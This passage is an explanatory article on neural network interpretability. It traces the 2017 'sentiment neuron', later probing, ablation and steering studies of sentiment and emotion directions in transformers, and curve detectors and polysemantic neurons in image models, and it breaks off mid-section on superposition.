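# Can a few readable units be found inside large neural networks, and what would that tell us about them?

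## What the question means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers chosen by an automatic procedure rather than a programmer. Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of the finished program do. One long-standing question is whether single parts have a meaning that a person could state in a few words, such as "this text is in French", and, if so, how much of the program's behaviour they account for. In a well-known case from 2017, researchers at OpenAI described one neuron in a text-predicting network whose value tracked whether a product review was positive or negative.

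### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron in such a network is a number that the network computes. The network takes a list of input numbers x₁ … xₙ, multiplies each by a fixed number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the neuron's activation on that input. A common choice for f is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Activations vary with the input while the weights stay fixed. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron also has outgoing weights, which determine how strongly its activation counts in later sums.

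A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text. It starts with random weights, so its first predictions are useless. Training compares each prediction with the piece that actually came next, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes that change. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. No one assigns a meaning to any neuron, and nothing in the procedure requires neurons to be understandable to a person.

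This is why people call trained weights opaque. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but the printout doesn't show what the weights do together. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare understanding a network to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, though a trained network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code. Elhage and colleagues also point out that developers and users keep discovering abilities in large models years after training, some of them harmful, which is one practical reason for wanting to understand how these models work.

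### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, passes through every layer of the network. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, so the residual stream after any layer is the sum of the token's original list and everything the layers so far have added. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

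Two kinds of layer alternate along the way. Attention layers move information from one token's list to another's. MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron) work on each token's list separately, in three steps. The layer multiplies the list x by a matrix of incoming weights, applies f to each resulting sum on its own, and multiplies the outcome by a matrix of outgoing weights before adding it to the stream:

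a = f(W_in x), then x becomes x + W_out a

The entries of a are the layer's neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. At that ratio, a network with 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3, and a residual stream of 10,000 numbers would have about 3.8 million MLP neurons. Elhage and colleagues count about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights in its MLP layers.

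Researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways, which causes confusion. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply it to any single number that a component outputs, which would make each entry of the residual stream a neuron too. There is a mathematical reason to distinguish these entries from neurons.

### Why neurons differ from arbitrary directions

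A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons or coordinates, treated as one quantity, such as half of neuron 1 plus half of neuron 2. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. Since there are infinitely many directions, it is fair to ask why anyone would expect single neurons in particular to be meaningful.

There is no good reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be readable. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a weight matrix, W_in, and returns its output through another, W_out. Suppose we rotate the stream, replacing every list of numbers x by Rx, where R is a rotation matrix, and also replace W_in by W_in Rᵀ and W_out by R W_out. The rotations cancel, so, leaving aside a rescaling step, each neuron receives exactly the same sum as before and the network behaves identically, although every coordinate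 of the stream now holds a mixture of the old coordinates.

The trick fails for the neurons because f acts on each of them separately. Suppose two neurons have sums of 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating first therefore changes the result, and in general no change to the neighbouring weights can make up for it. Elhage and colleagues say that MLP activations have a "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture encourages features, the properties of the input that the network represents, to line up with single neurons. A feature with its own neuron can have a cut-off below which it contributes nothing, without affecting the other features. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that features line up this way, and the argument doesn't show how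 many do.

The argument about the residual stream also needs a qualification. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that some of the stream's coordinates in trained transformers take extreme values far more often than a random direction would. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a standard routine for updating weights, because it scales each weight's update separately. The coordinates therefore have some special status, but this is apparently a by-product of training. Transformers that had to pass everything through random rotations trained just as well.

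### Probe, ablation and steering on five neurons

A unit is any single part of a network, such as a neuron or a direction, that someone proposes as a carrier of meaning. Researchers have three basic ways of testing what a unit does. An invented layer of five neurons shows how the tests differ. The table gives each neuron's activation on four texts and its weight in a "French score". The network predicts a French word next whenever that score is above 1.

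| Neuron | French letter | French recipe | English letter | English chess report | Weight on the French score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *French score* | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | |

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. Given these four texts with the labels "French" and "English", a probe can rely on neuron 1 alone, which separates them perfectly. The number of neurons it uses depends partly on the training method. Sajjad and colleagues explain that a penalty on the absolute size of the probe's weights (L1) pushes it towards a few specialised neurons, while a penalty on their squares (L2) spreads the weight over groups. Here the L1 version would use only neuron 1, and the L2 version would also give some weight to neurons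 3 and 4. So a probe may return a single neuron because of the penalty used in training. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples, so careful studies also run it on meaningless control labels.

Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with zero, or with its average, and measuring how the network's output changes. Zeroing neuron 1 changes nothing, since its weight on the French score is 0. Zeroing neuron 3 drops the recipe's score from 3 to 0, and the network no longer continues it in French. It still continues the French letter in French, because neuron 2 also adds to that letter's score. Zeroing neuron 2 alone lowers the letter's score from 6 to 3 without changing any prediction, but after zeroing 2 and 3 together, the network no longer continues any text in French. Testing single neurons can therefore miss a group in which one neuron's effect is enough when another is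 removed. Testing every group soon becomes impossible, because five neurons form 31 groups and each further neuron roughly doubles the number.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Neuron 3 averages 2.25 over the four texts. If a researcher uses that average instead of zero, the model still continues the recipe in French, and it now also continues the English letter in French, since the letter's score rises to 2.25.

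Steering sets a unit's activation, or adds to it, to see how the output changes. Setting neuron 3's activation to 3 on the English letter makes the network predict French. Setting neuron 2's activation to 3 does the same, although neuron 2 stays at zero on French recipes and plays no part in how the network handles them. Successful steering shows that a unit can change the output, but it is weaker evidence about what the unit does on ordinary text.

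### Four claims and two kinds of "few"

The claim "we found the French neuron" could mean that the neuron's activation predicts whether text is French better than guessing would. It could mean that the neuron holds most of the layer's information about French, so that a probe on it alone does about as well as a probe on the whole layer. It could also mean that the network uses the neuron to produce French, or that the neuron does nothing unrelated to French.

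In the toy layer, neuron 1 meets the standards for reading and for information, but the network doesn't use it for French. The network instead computes the French score from the combination "neuron 2 plus neuron 3 minus neuron 4", which separates the languages just as well. Neuron 2 misses half of the French texts. Neuron 3 also responds to chess, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

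Each claim needs its own evidence. Sajjad and colleagues stress that matching neurons to concepts does not show that those neurons matter for the model's output. Showing that requires intervening on them. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field's vocabulary, describe the dispute over correlation and causation as one that interpretability researchers have already had and are now repeating with newer methods.

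The claim that a neuron does nothing else is the hardest to establish, because it covers inputs nobody has tried. Without the chess report in the table, neuron 3 would seem to respond only to French. To look for responses that their collection of texts would miss, some researchers generate artificial inputs that activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The claim also covers the neuron's effects on the network's output, since a neuron that responds only to French could still contribute to a dozen different behaviours.

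"Few" can mean few units for one behaviour or few units for the whole network. In the toy layer, three neurons carry the French behaviour. If a large network had 10,000 behaviours and each ran through three neurons of its own, every behaviour would have a short explanation, but explaining the whole network would take 30,000 neurons. Conversely, twenty neurons that are each either on or off can form more than a million patterns. A description of the whole layer would list only twenty parts, but any one behaviour might depend on all of them. Evidence that few units carry one behaviour therefore does little to show whether few units explain a whole network, though people often infer one from the other.

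### The older dispute about brains

Neuroscientists argued over a version of this question long before language models existed. The "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother, in whatever form she appears. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the name to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told in a course at MIT around 1969. In the tale, a surgeon removes all of the roughly 18,000 neurons in a patient's brain that respond only to his mother. The patient can still think of mothers in general but no longer of his own. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed nearly the same kind of cell in 1967, which he called the gnostic neuron. As Gross describes the idea, many duplicate cells could stand for the same grandmother, so losing one or two might do no harm, and neuron 2 poses the same difficulty for ablation.

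Horace Barlow took a more moderate position in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). He held that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as it can with the fewest possible active neurons, an idea now known as sparse coding. He thought a single cell was too few to capture a percept, and that a perception was instead the activity of a small group of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for. He called these neurons "cardinal" cells because the church has many cardinals but only one pope. Barlow wanted the number of cells active at any moment to be small, but he accepted that the total number could be enormous.

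The opposing idea was distributed representation. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast a local scheme, with one computing element for each thing, with a scheme in which each thing is a pattern over many elements and each element takes part in many patterns. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defended a related view in the same decade. One attraction of distributed representation is generalisation. If similar things have similar patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions automatically becomes more likely to predict that gorillas do too.

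Their other argument is that a code can be more efficient when each element is less precise. Suppose on/off elements have to record the position of a dot on a plane. With one element per small square, 10,000 elements distinguish only 100 positions along each side. Suppose instead that each element covers a large circular zone, and the zones overlap. The overall pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and a moving dot crosses more edges when the zones are larger. In a space of k dimensions, with n elements whose zones have radius r, accuracy grows in proportion to n·rᵏ⁻¹. Doubling the radius in six dimensions therefore improves accuracy 32-fold, even though each element becomes less precise. Someone who studied the elements one at a time would underestimate the accuracy of the whole code.

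Hinton and colleagues allowed different modules to handle different kinds of thing, which made their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They conceded that a local scheme makes it easier for the person who built a network to know what its parts stand for, but warned that this understanding can be an illusion if the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions. Their efficient code works only when few items are present at once, because with many dots on the plane the zones fill up and different arrangements produce the same pattern. The same condition is central to superposition, the more recent idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

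## The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) investigated whether a network trained only to predict text would learn a concept that people normally teach with labelled examples. They chose sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. They did not set out to find a readable neuron. Earlier researchers had trained networks on novels and then tested them on product reviews, with weak results. Radford and colleagues suspected that this was partly because novels differ from reviews and partly because the networks were small, so they trained a large network on reviews.

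### The network and its training

The training text was more than 82 million Amazon reviews written between 1996 and 2014, about 38 billion bytes. A byte is roughly one character of English. The network was trained only to predict the next byte, and its training used no labels showing which reviews were favourable.

The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 neurons. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design than the transformer. It reads a text in order and carries one fixed-size memory along, where a transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token. At each byte, every neuron updates a memory cell c and produces a hidden value h:

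c_new = f · c_old + i · u

h = o · tanh(c_new)

Here f, i and o are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1, and u is the proposed new content. The network recomputes all four at every byte, using that byte and the previous hidden values of all the neurons. When f is close to 1 and i is close to 0, the cell keeps its old value, so a neuron can retain information for several sentences. In the multiplicative version, the current byte also rescales the previous hidden values before they enter these calculations.

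Training took about a month on four graphics processors and went through the reviews once. The finished network achieved 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to giving the correct next byte a geometric mean probability of about 46%. It had roughly one weight per review, which left little room for storing the reviews themselves.

### How a penalty pointed to one neuron

To test what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran a text through it, recorded the 4,096 cell values after the last byte, and trained a linear probe on those values using labelled examples. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe classified 91.8% of sentences correctly, beating the previous record of 90.2%, set by a combination of 30 models. According to *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the OpenAI blog post that announced the result, the probe needed only 11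 labelled sentences to match one earlier neural network and 232 to match the 30-model combination. Both earlier systems had trained on 6,920.

This efficiency was the first clue that only a few neurons mattered for sentiment. The probe used an L1 penalty, which pushes it to rely on few neurons, and with few labels it did better than a version with an L2 penalty. An L1 penalty helps when most inputs are irrelevant to the task. When the researchers looked at the weights, they noticed that the probe used surprisingly few neurons and that one of them tracked sentiment by itself.

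Radford and colleagues then tested that neuron on IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews. Its final values formed two separate humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, slightly more than a strong supervised classifier based on short word sequences (91.87%) but less than the best method at the time (94.09%). A probe on all 4,096 neurons reached 92.88%. They took the small difference between the probe and the single neuron to suggest that this neuron held almost all the sentiment information the network retained.

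The 91.8% on the Stanford sentences is sometimes quoted as the neuron's score, but it belongs to the probe on the whole layer.

The network did less well further from its training data. It had no clear advantage over other unsupervised methods at telling subjective sentences from objective ones. On a set of 598,000 Yelp reviews, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using 10,000 times as many added little more than one percentage point. Accuracy reached 95.22%, just below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that counted common word sequences. The early plateau fits a probe that relies mainly on one neuron, because ten examples are enough to set a cut-off on a single number. Radford and colleagues mention other causes. The network learned nothing from Amazon reviews about hospitality or atmosphere, which matter on Yelp, and because it worked byte by byte, it seemed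 to concentrate on the last few sentences of a long text. A linear classifier on fixed inputs also stops improving at some point.

### Writing reviews with the neuron held fixed

A network that predicts the next byte can also generate text by repeatedly choosing a byte according to its predictions and appending it. Radford and colleagues had the network generate reviews while setting the sentiment neuron's hidden value at every step to 1 for positive text or −1 for negative text. With the neuron at 1, the network produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!" With the neuron at −1, it produced a complaint about a blank package, described as "a waste of time and money".

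The control was imperfect. One of the negative reviews opens with "Great little item" before describing the trouble of attaching it to a crib, and another begins "great product but no seller". One of the positive reviews includes a nearly meaningless passage about a newsletter. A later version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, submitted to a 2018 conference, acknowledges that the negative reviews sometimes contain positive sentences and suggests that this may be because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

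The experiment is suggestive but limited evidence that the network uses the neuron. The study includes ten samples but no success rate. The network also can't produce the values 1 and −1 on its own, because h is a gate below 1 multiplied by a tanh whose magnitude is always below 1. It can approach these values on ordinary text, but would be unlikely to stay near them for a whole review. Like any steering experiment, this one shows that the neuron can influence the output, but not how much the network normally depends on it.

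### Was it an accident?

OpenAI's post described the phenomenon as a general property of certain large networks that learn to predict the next step of their inputs. There is decent evidence that the result can be repeated with this design. The 2018 version reports a second network, trained with a slightly different way of expressing the weights, whose best single neuron scored 92.42% on IMDB. Two other groups rebuilt the network and also found a sentiment neuron, though in their versions high values meant negative text. This reversal is unsurprising, because training doesn't determine which end of a neuron's range stands for which sentiment. But these networks were near-copies of the original, so they are weak evidence about networks with other designs or training data.

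Radford and colleagues leave open why sentiment has its own neuron, but they offer two guesses. One is that sentiment helps predict the text throughout a review, since an angry writer is more likely to write "broke" than "beautiful". The other is that the LSTM architecture may have helped. Its gates multiply each neuron's memory separately, so a property with its own neuron can be kept or erased without affecting anything else. This is the previous section's argument about privileged bases, with gates in place of the ReLU. The first guess depends on the training data and the second on the architecture, and researchers changed both when they moved to transformers trained on general text.

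### What a gap of 0.58 points can show

The IMDB test set contains 25,000 reviews. The single neuron, with 92.30% accuracy, misclassifies 1,925 of them. The whole layer, with 92.88% accuracy, misclassifies 1,780, so adding the other 4,095 neurons reduces the errors by 145.

That figure is a net gain. The two classifiers would disagree on 145 reviews if the neuron's errors included all of the whole layer's, and on 3,705 if they had no errors in common. The accuracies alone don't determine where the true number lies between these limits, so the other neurons may change the classifications of many more than 145 reviews, correcting some and making others wrong.

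A more serious problem is that the comparison measures what the other neurons add to the sentiment neuron, not what they contain. Suppose five neurons each classify the same 1,000 reviews, and all five misclassify 70 of them, perhaps because those reviews are sarcastic. Neuron 1 also gets 6 others wrong. Neurons 2 to 5 each get 20 others wrong, and no two neurons share any of these extra mistakes. Neuron 1 alone is right on 924 reviews, and each of the others on 910. A majority vote is right on 930, because at most one neuron is wrong on any review outside the shared 70. In a second layer, neuron 1 might be just as good and the other four pure noise.

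| Accuracy of a classifier that uses | Five redundant neurons | One carrier, four noise neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 only | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| All five neurons | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Neurons 2 to 5 only | 93.0% | 50% |

The 2017 comparison corresponds to the first two rows, which look almost the same for both layers. The layers differ in the third row, because deleting the best neuron from the redundant layer would cause no loss.

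The L1 penalty makes this mistake easier, because it hides redundancy. Suppose five neurons carry nearly the same information, but neuron 1 ranges from −1 to 1 and the other four from −0.8 to 0.8. If the classifier needs a score of 2 for a clearly positive review, it can put a weight of 2 on neuron 1, for an L1 penalty of 2, or a weight of 2.5 on one of the others, for a penalty of 2.5. Any mixture has a penalty in between, so the solution with the smallest penalty uses only neuron 1. An L2 penalty would be 4 for neuron 1 alone and only about 1.1 for equal weights on all five. The 2017 probe's use of only a few neurons is therefore weak evidence that only a few carried sentiment.

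### Removing the neuron

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) used the weights OpenAI had released to train classifiers on all 4,096 neurons, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on the remaining 4,095. Besides the Stanford sentences and IMDB, they used short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and customer reviews from Amazon.

| Accuracy (%) | Stanford sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
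|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| Without the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the neuron cost at most 0.66 points. On the Stanford sentences accuracy even rose slightly, though by too little to mean much. The real layer therefore resembles the redundant column of the invented example. The table also shows that IMDB was a favourable test for the neuron. On the three sets of short texts, the neuron alone was about three points behind the full layer, compared with less than one on IMDB. (The IMDB figures differ a little from those of 2017 because Donnelly and Roegiest divided the data differently.)

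They also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford sentences, each using 100 neurons drawn at random from the layer. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, and a few other neurons rivalled it individually. Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that a meaningful amount of sentiment information lies outside the neuron, which is clearly right. It would still be odd to describe sentiment as evenly distributed in this network, because one neuron did nearly as well as a random hundred and many of the others predicted sentiment poorly on their own.

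Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input but left it in the running network. In an LSTM, every neuron's hidden value feeds into the gates of all the others at the next byte, so the other neurons may have received their information about sentiment from this one. Zeroing the neuron while the network processes text might do far more damage. The experiment shows that other neurons also carry sentiment information, but it doesn't show whether the network relies on this one.

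Donnelly and Roegiest also tested what the final values measure by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence. The accuracy of the full-layer classifier fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead lowered it to 72.16%. One extra word had little effect on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten extra words brought accuracy there close to chance too. A classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole text lost almost no accuracy. Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, and the final state of the whole network similarly reflects how a text ends, which for most reviews agrees with the overall verdict.

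### A sentiment direction in transformers

Six years after the original study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for sentiment in transformers trained on general text. It studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion weights, and searched the residual stream for a direction rather than a single coordinate.

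They filled a template ("I thought this movie was …") with positive or negative adjectives and recorded the residual stream, the model's list of numbers for a token, at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods subtracts the average list for the negative adjectives from the average for the positive ones. This gives a direction d, and the sentiment reading of any other token is how far its list extends along d. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the five methods found similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 (1 means identical, and random directions scored below 0.03). About 30 adjectives of each kind were enough to find a direction whose extreme values also made sense on web text and, in a larger model, on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The reading also responds to context. In sentences such as "You never fail", the reading at the negated word is negative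 in the early layers and positive in later ones.

To test whether the models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment. While the model processed one text, they replaced only the part of its residual stream along d with the corresponding part from the other text. If x and y are the two lists of numbers and d has length 1, the new list is

x − (x·d)d + (y·d)d

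In the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, doing this in one layer reversed the model's answer on 53.5% of the Stanford pairs, whereas a random direction reversed 0.6%. The 53.5% came from the strongest of the five methods, which trains the direction to change the model's answers when swapped. Directions from the other four, which only separate or group the adjectives, reversed between 12% and 17%. So directions that look alike can differ greatly in their effects. Tigges and colleagues also warn that the strongest method may overfit to its data or push the model into states it wouldn't normally enter.

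Their ablation used the largest Pythia model. They appended "Review Sentiment:" to sentences from the Stanford set and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. They kept only sentences that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and in every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of the 50 points it had above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1%.

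The 2017 study lacked this kind of evidence, which comes from removing the unit while the network is running. Without the direction, the model kept about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy. In a separate experiment on the film template, Tigges and colleagues identified nine attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) that carry out the task in the smallest GPT-2. Swapping everything these heads received from the adjective and the verb reversed 97% of the answers, compared with 58% when only the sentiment direction was swapped.

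### Sentiment stored at commas

Tigges and colleagues included the comma requirement because they had noticed that the models collect sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, full stops and names, and read it from there later. When they removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half the effect of removing it everywhere. Replacing the commas' entire lists of numbers with an average lowered accuracy by 19 points. Since the two drops are nearly equal, most of what the commas contribute to this task probably lies along the sentiment direction.

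A second experiment used short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The model has to predict whether one of them feels "excited" or "nervous". Tigges and colleagues replaced the information that attention heads read from the clause about parties with information from the opposite clause. Doing this for the words before the comma reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 38%, and doing it for the commas alone reduced it by 37%. Punctuation mattered more, relative to the words before it, when the answer was further away. The full stops at the end of the statements had 0.29 times the effect of the words before them when there was no text in between, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 irrelevant tokens in between.

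The 2017 network did something similar. OpenAI's post describes a sentence ending in "got lost in the film", where the sentiment neuron's value dropped after "lost" and dropped further by the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. An LSTM has to keep a running summary because it can't look back at earlier words. The transformers that Tigges and colleagues studied stored summaries even though they could look back. Finding sentiment therefore depends partly on where in the text one looks, and a study that examined only the emotional words would have missed a good part of it.

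### The neurons behind the direction

Single neurons still have a role in this account. Tigges and colleagues compared the MLP neurons' outgoing weights with the sentiment direction in the smallest GPT-2. Most were not closely aligned with it, but a few neurons pushed strongly along it, and those they inspected had specific, readable triggers. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Another responds to negative words after contractions like "didn't", and a third to "but" after "not bad". The researchers traced the "not hesitate" neuron back to an earlier neuron that responds to "not", "don't" and similar words.

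These neurons seem to make corrections when a word's usual sentiment is misleading, and their contributions add up along the direction. Tigges and colleagues call the examples anecdotal, and we can't tell how typical such neurons are from four or five chosen from the extremes. But the examples do show that individually readable neurons can contribute to a direction spread over many coordinates, so finding the direction is not evidence against readable neurons.

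GPT-2 may still have a sentiment neuron. Tigges and colleagues looked for a representation of sentiment in the residual stream, and their findings don't rule out an MLP neuron that tracks sentiment as well as the 2017 neuron did.

### Emotions in newer models

Since 2025, researchers have moved from a single positive-to-negative scale to particular emotions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied six emotions in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They had the model respond to the same everyday situations in each emotional tone, then subtracted the average activations across all six tones from those for each tone. This gave a direction for each emotion. Adding a direction to the residual stream, without any instruction about tone, produced the intended emotion in 91% of new cases.

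Wang and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible for expressing each emotion. They measured a neuron's contribution to an emotion by multiplying its activation by how far its outgoing weights point along the emotion's direction. They ranked the neurons in each layer by this number and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. Most of the drop in the emotion's expression came from the first two to four neurons per layer, and zeroing as many as 128 per layer added little. They conclude that only a few neurons dominate the expression of emotion.

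The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because Wang and colleagues measured the drop along the same direction they had used to choose the neurons. Removing neurons chosen because they write to a direction will lower the reading along it, whether or not the model's text becomes less angry or sad. They tested the generated text in the opposite experiment, where they adjusted selected neurons and attention heads together and obtained the intended emotion in 99.65% of cases, compared with 98.96% for asking the model. This shows that the selected parts are enough to produce an emotion, but not that the model needs them. Wang and colleagues also report that when an earlier group masked its "emotion neurons", the effects were inconsistent or trivial, which resembles what Donnelly and Roegiest found.

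The largest of these studies concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and derived a direction for each emotion from the average activations. The main axis along which these directions differed was close to sentiment. It ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. But it accounted for only 26% of the variation. A second axis, related to how intense an emotion is, accounted for 15%.

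Tigges and colleagues had suspected that their sentiment direction might be the common part of several more specific ones. Something like this appears to be true in Sonnet 4.5. The model has a single positive-to-negative axis, but most of what distinguishes one emotion from another lies in other directions.

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect the model's behavior. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect correlated strongly (0.85) with how well the direction had predicted the model's choices beforehand. They stress that these results don't imply that the model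 has feelings.

The emotion directions are local, like the sentiment neuron. They track the emotion that matters for the current phrase, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no direction that steadily represents a character's mood throughout a conversation. One candidate, a probe trained on dialogues to identify a speaker's hidden emotion, had apparently learned peculiarities of those dialogues. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases, but the passages in ordinary documents with the highest readings had little to do with emotion.

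Other recent studies suggest that emotion directions are common. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that adding them changes the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million weights. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) finds them consistent across datasets and languages, as long as the training data cover the language reasonably well. It is less clear how far different models share the same directions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) points out that a single direction can work when transferred to another model even if the relations among a group of emotions do not carry over.

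### Which of the four claims survived

The claim that the neuron's activation predicts sentiment still holds for reviews, provided that sentiment means the tone of the most recent text. This is the easiest of the four claims to satisfy, and the repeated training runs support it.

OpenAI's statement that the neuron contains "almost all of the sentiment signal" is partly right. The neuron holds most of the information a classifier needs, at least for long film reviews. But the rest of the layer holds it too, so the statement is misleading if it suggests that little would be left without the neuron.

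It is still unclear whether the network uses the neuron, because the evidence is only ten reviews written under an artificial setting. The evidence for transformers is much stronger, but it concerns a direction rather than a single neuron, and that direction accounts for most of one model's performance on one task.

The claim that the neuron tracks only sentiment never had much support. Radford and colleagues examined it on reviews, in a network trained only on reviews, so they had little chance of seeing it respond to anything unrelated. They also didn't test whether it helps predict things like spelling or sentence length. The work on emotions gives some reason to doubt that "sentiment" fully describes what the direction in transformers does, even with emotional text.

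## The view that most neurons are readable as they are

Some researchers think that neurons like the sentiment neuron are typical. They think that someone who looked closely enough could say in a sentence or two what almost any neuron in a large network does, and that researchers can therefore study the network directly instead of first translating it into other units.

### Curve detectors in an image model

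In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made the best-known early case for this approach. After spending thousands of hours on individual neurons, many of them in InceptionV1, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into categories, they had come to believe that a typical neuron is understandable. Their formal claim was more cautious, that features correspond to directions and that single neurons are often, though not always, the most helpful directions to look at.

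An image network such as InceptionV1 applies each neuron with the same weights at every position in the picture, so the neuron can respond to its pattern wherever it occurs. The article's main example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

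Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what activates the neurons. Images generated to activate one of them contain curves, as do the photographs that activate it most. Drawn curves also activate it, but only near a particular orientation. As a photograph rotates, the neuron gradually stops responding and the next one in the family starts.

The other three arguments concern the weights. A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers, through small grids with one weight per position. In the grid for an earlier curve detector, the weights along the curve are positive if the two detectors have the same orientation and negative if they have opposite orientations. Later neurons combine the curve detectors' outputs to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights by hand according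 to this account, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

This is much stronger evidence than anyone had for the sentiment neuron, because it covers both where the activation comes from and how the network uses it. Olah and colleagues still couldn't rule out a rare second trigger, and they didn't understand many of the smaller weights. Curves are also a fairly easy case, since they are similar to the plain edges that everyone agrees early layers detect.

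A less obvious family of neurons may support the view better. Some early neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their window and smooth areas on the other, which helps the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They confused the researchers at first but seemed simple in retrospect. So a neuron can look meaningless just because nobody has yet thought of the right description.

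### The cat-and-car neuron

Olah and colleagues didn't think every neuron could be read this way. Neuron 55 in a later layer, 4e, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the researchers denied that it was responding to a subtle property these have in common. They called such neurons polysemantic.

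A polysemantic neuron has several unrelated triggers, which makes its connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A neuron whose triggers are related doesn't count as polysemantic. InceptionV1, for example, detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately, then combines them in neurons that respond to both, and these neurons don't count because both triggers are dog heads.

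The article also proposed an explanation. Layer 4c contains a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. The researchers found no equally pure car detector in the next layer. Instead, the car neuron fed several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was saving space by storing "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, which they called superposition, and that a later layer could tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appeared together.

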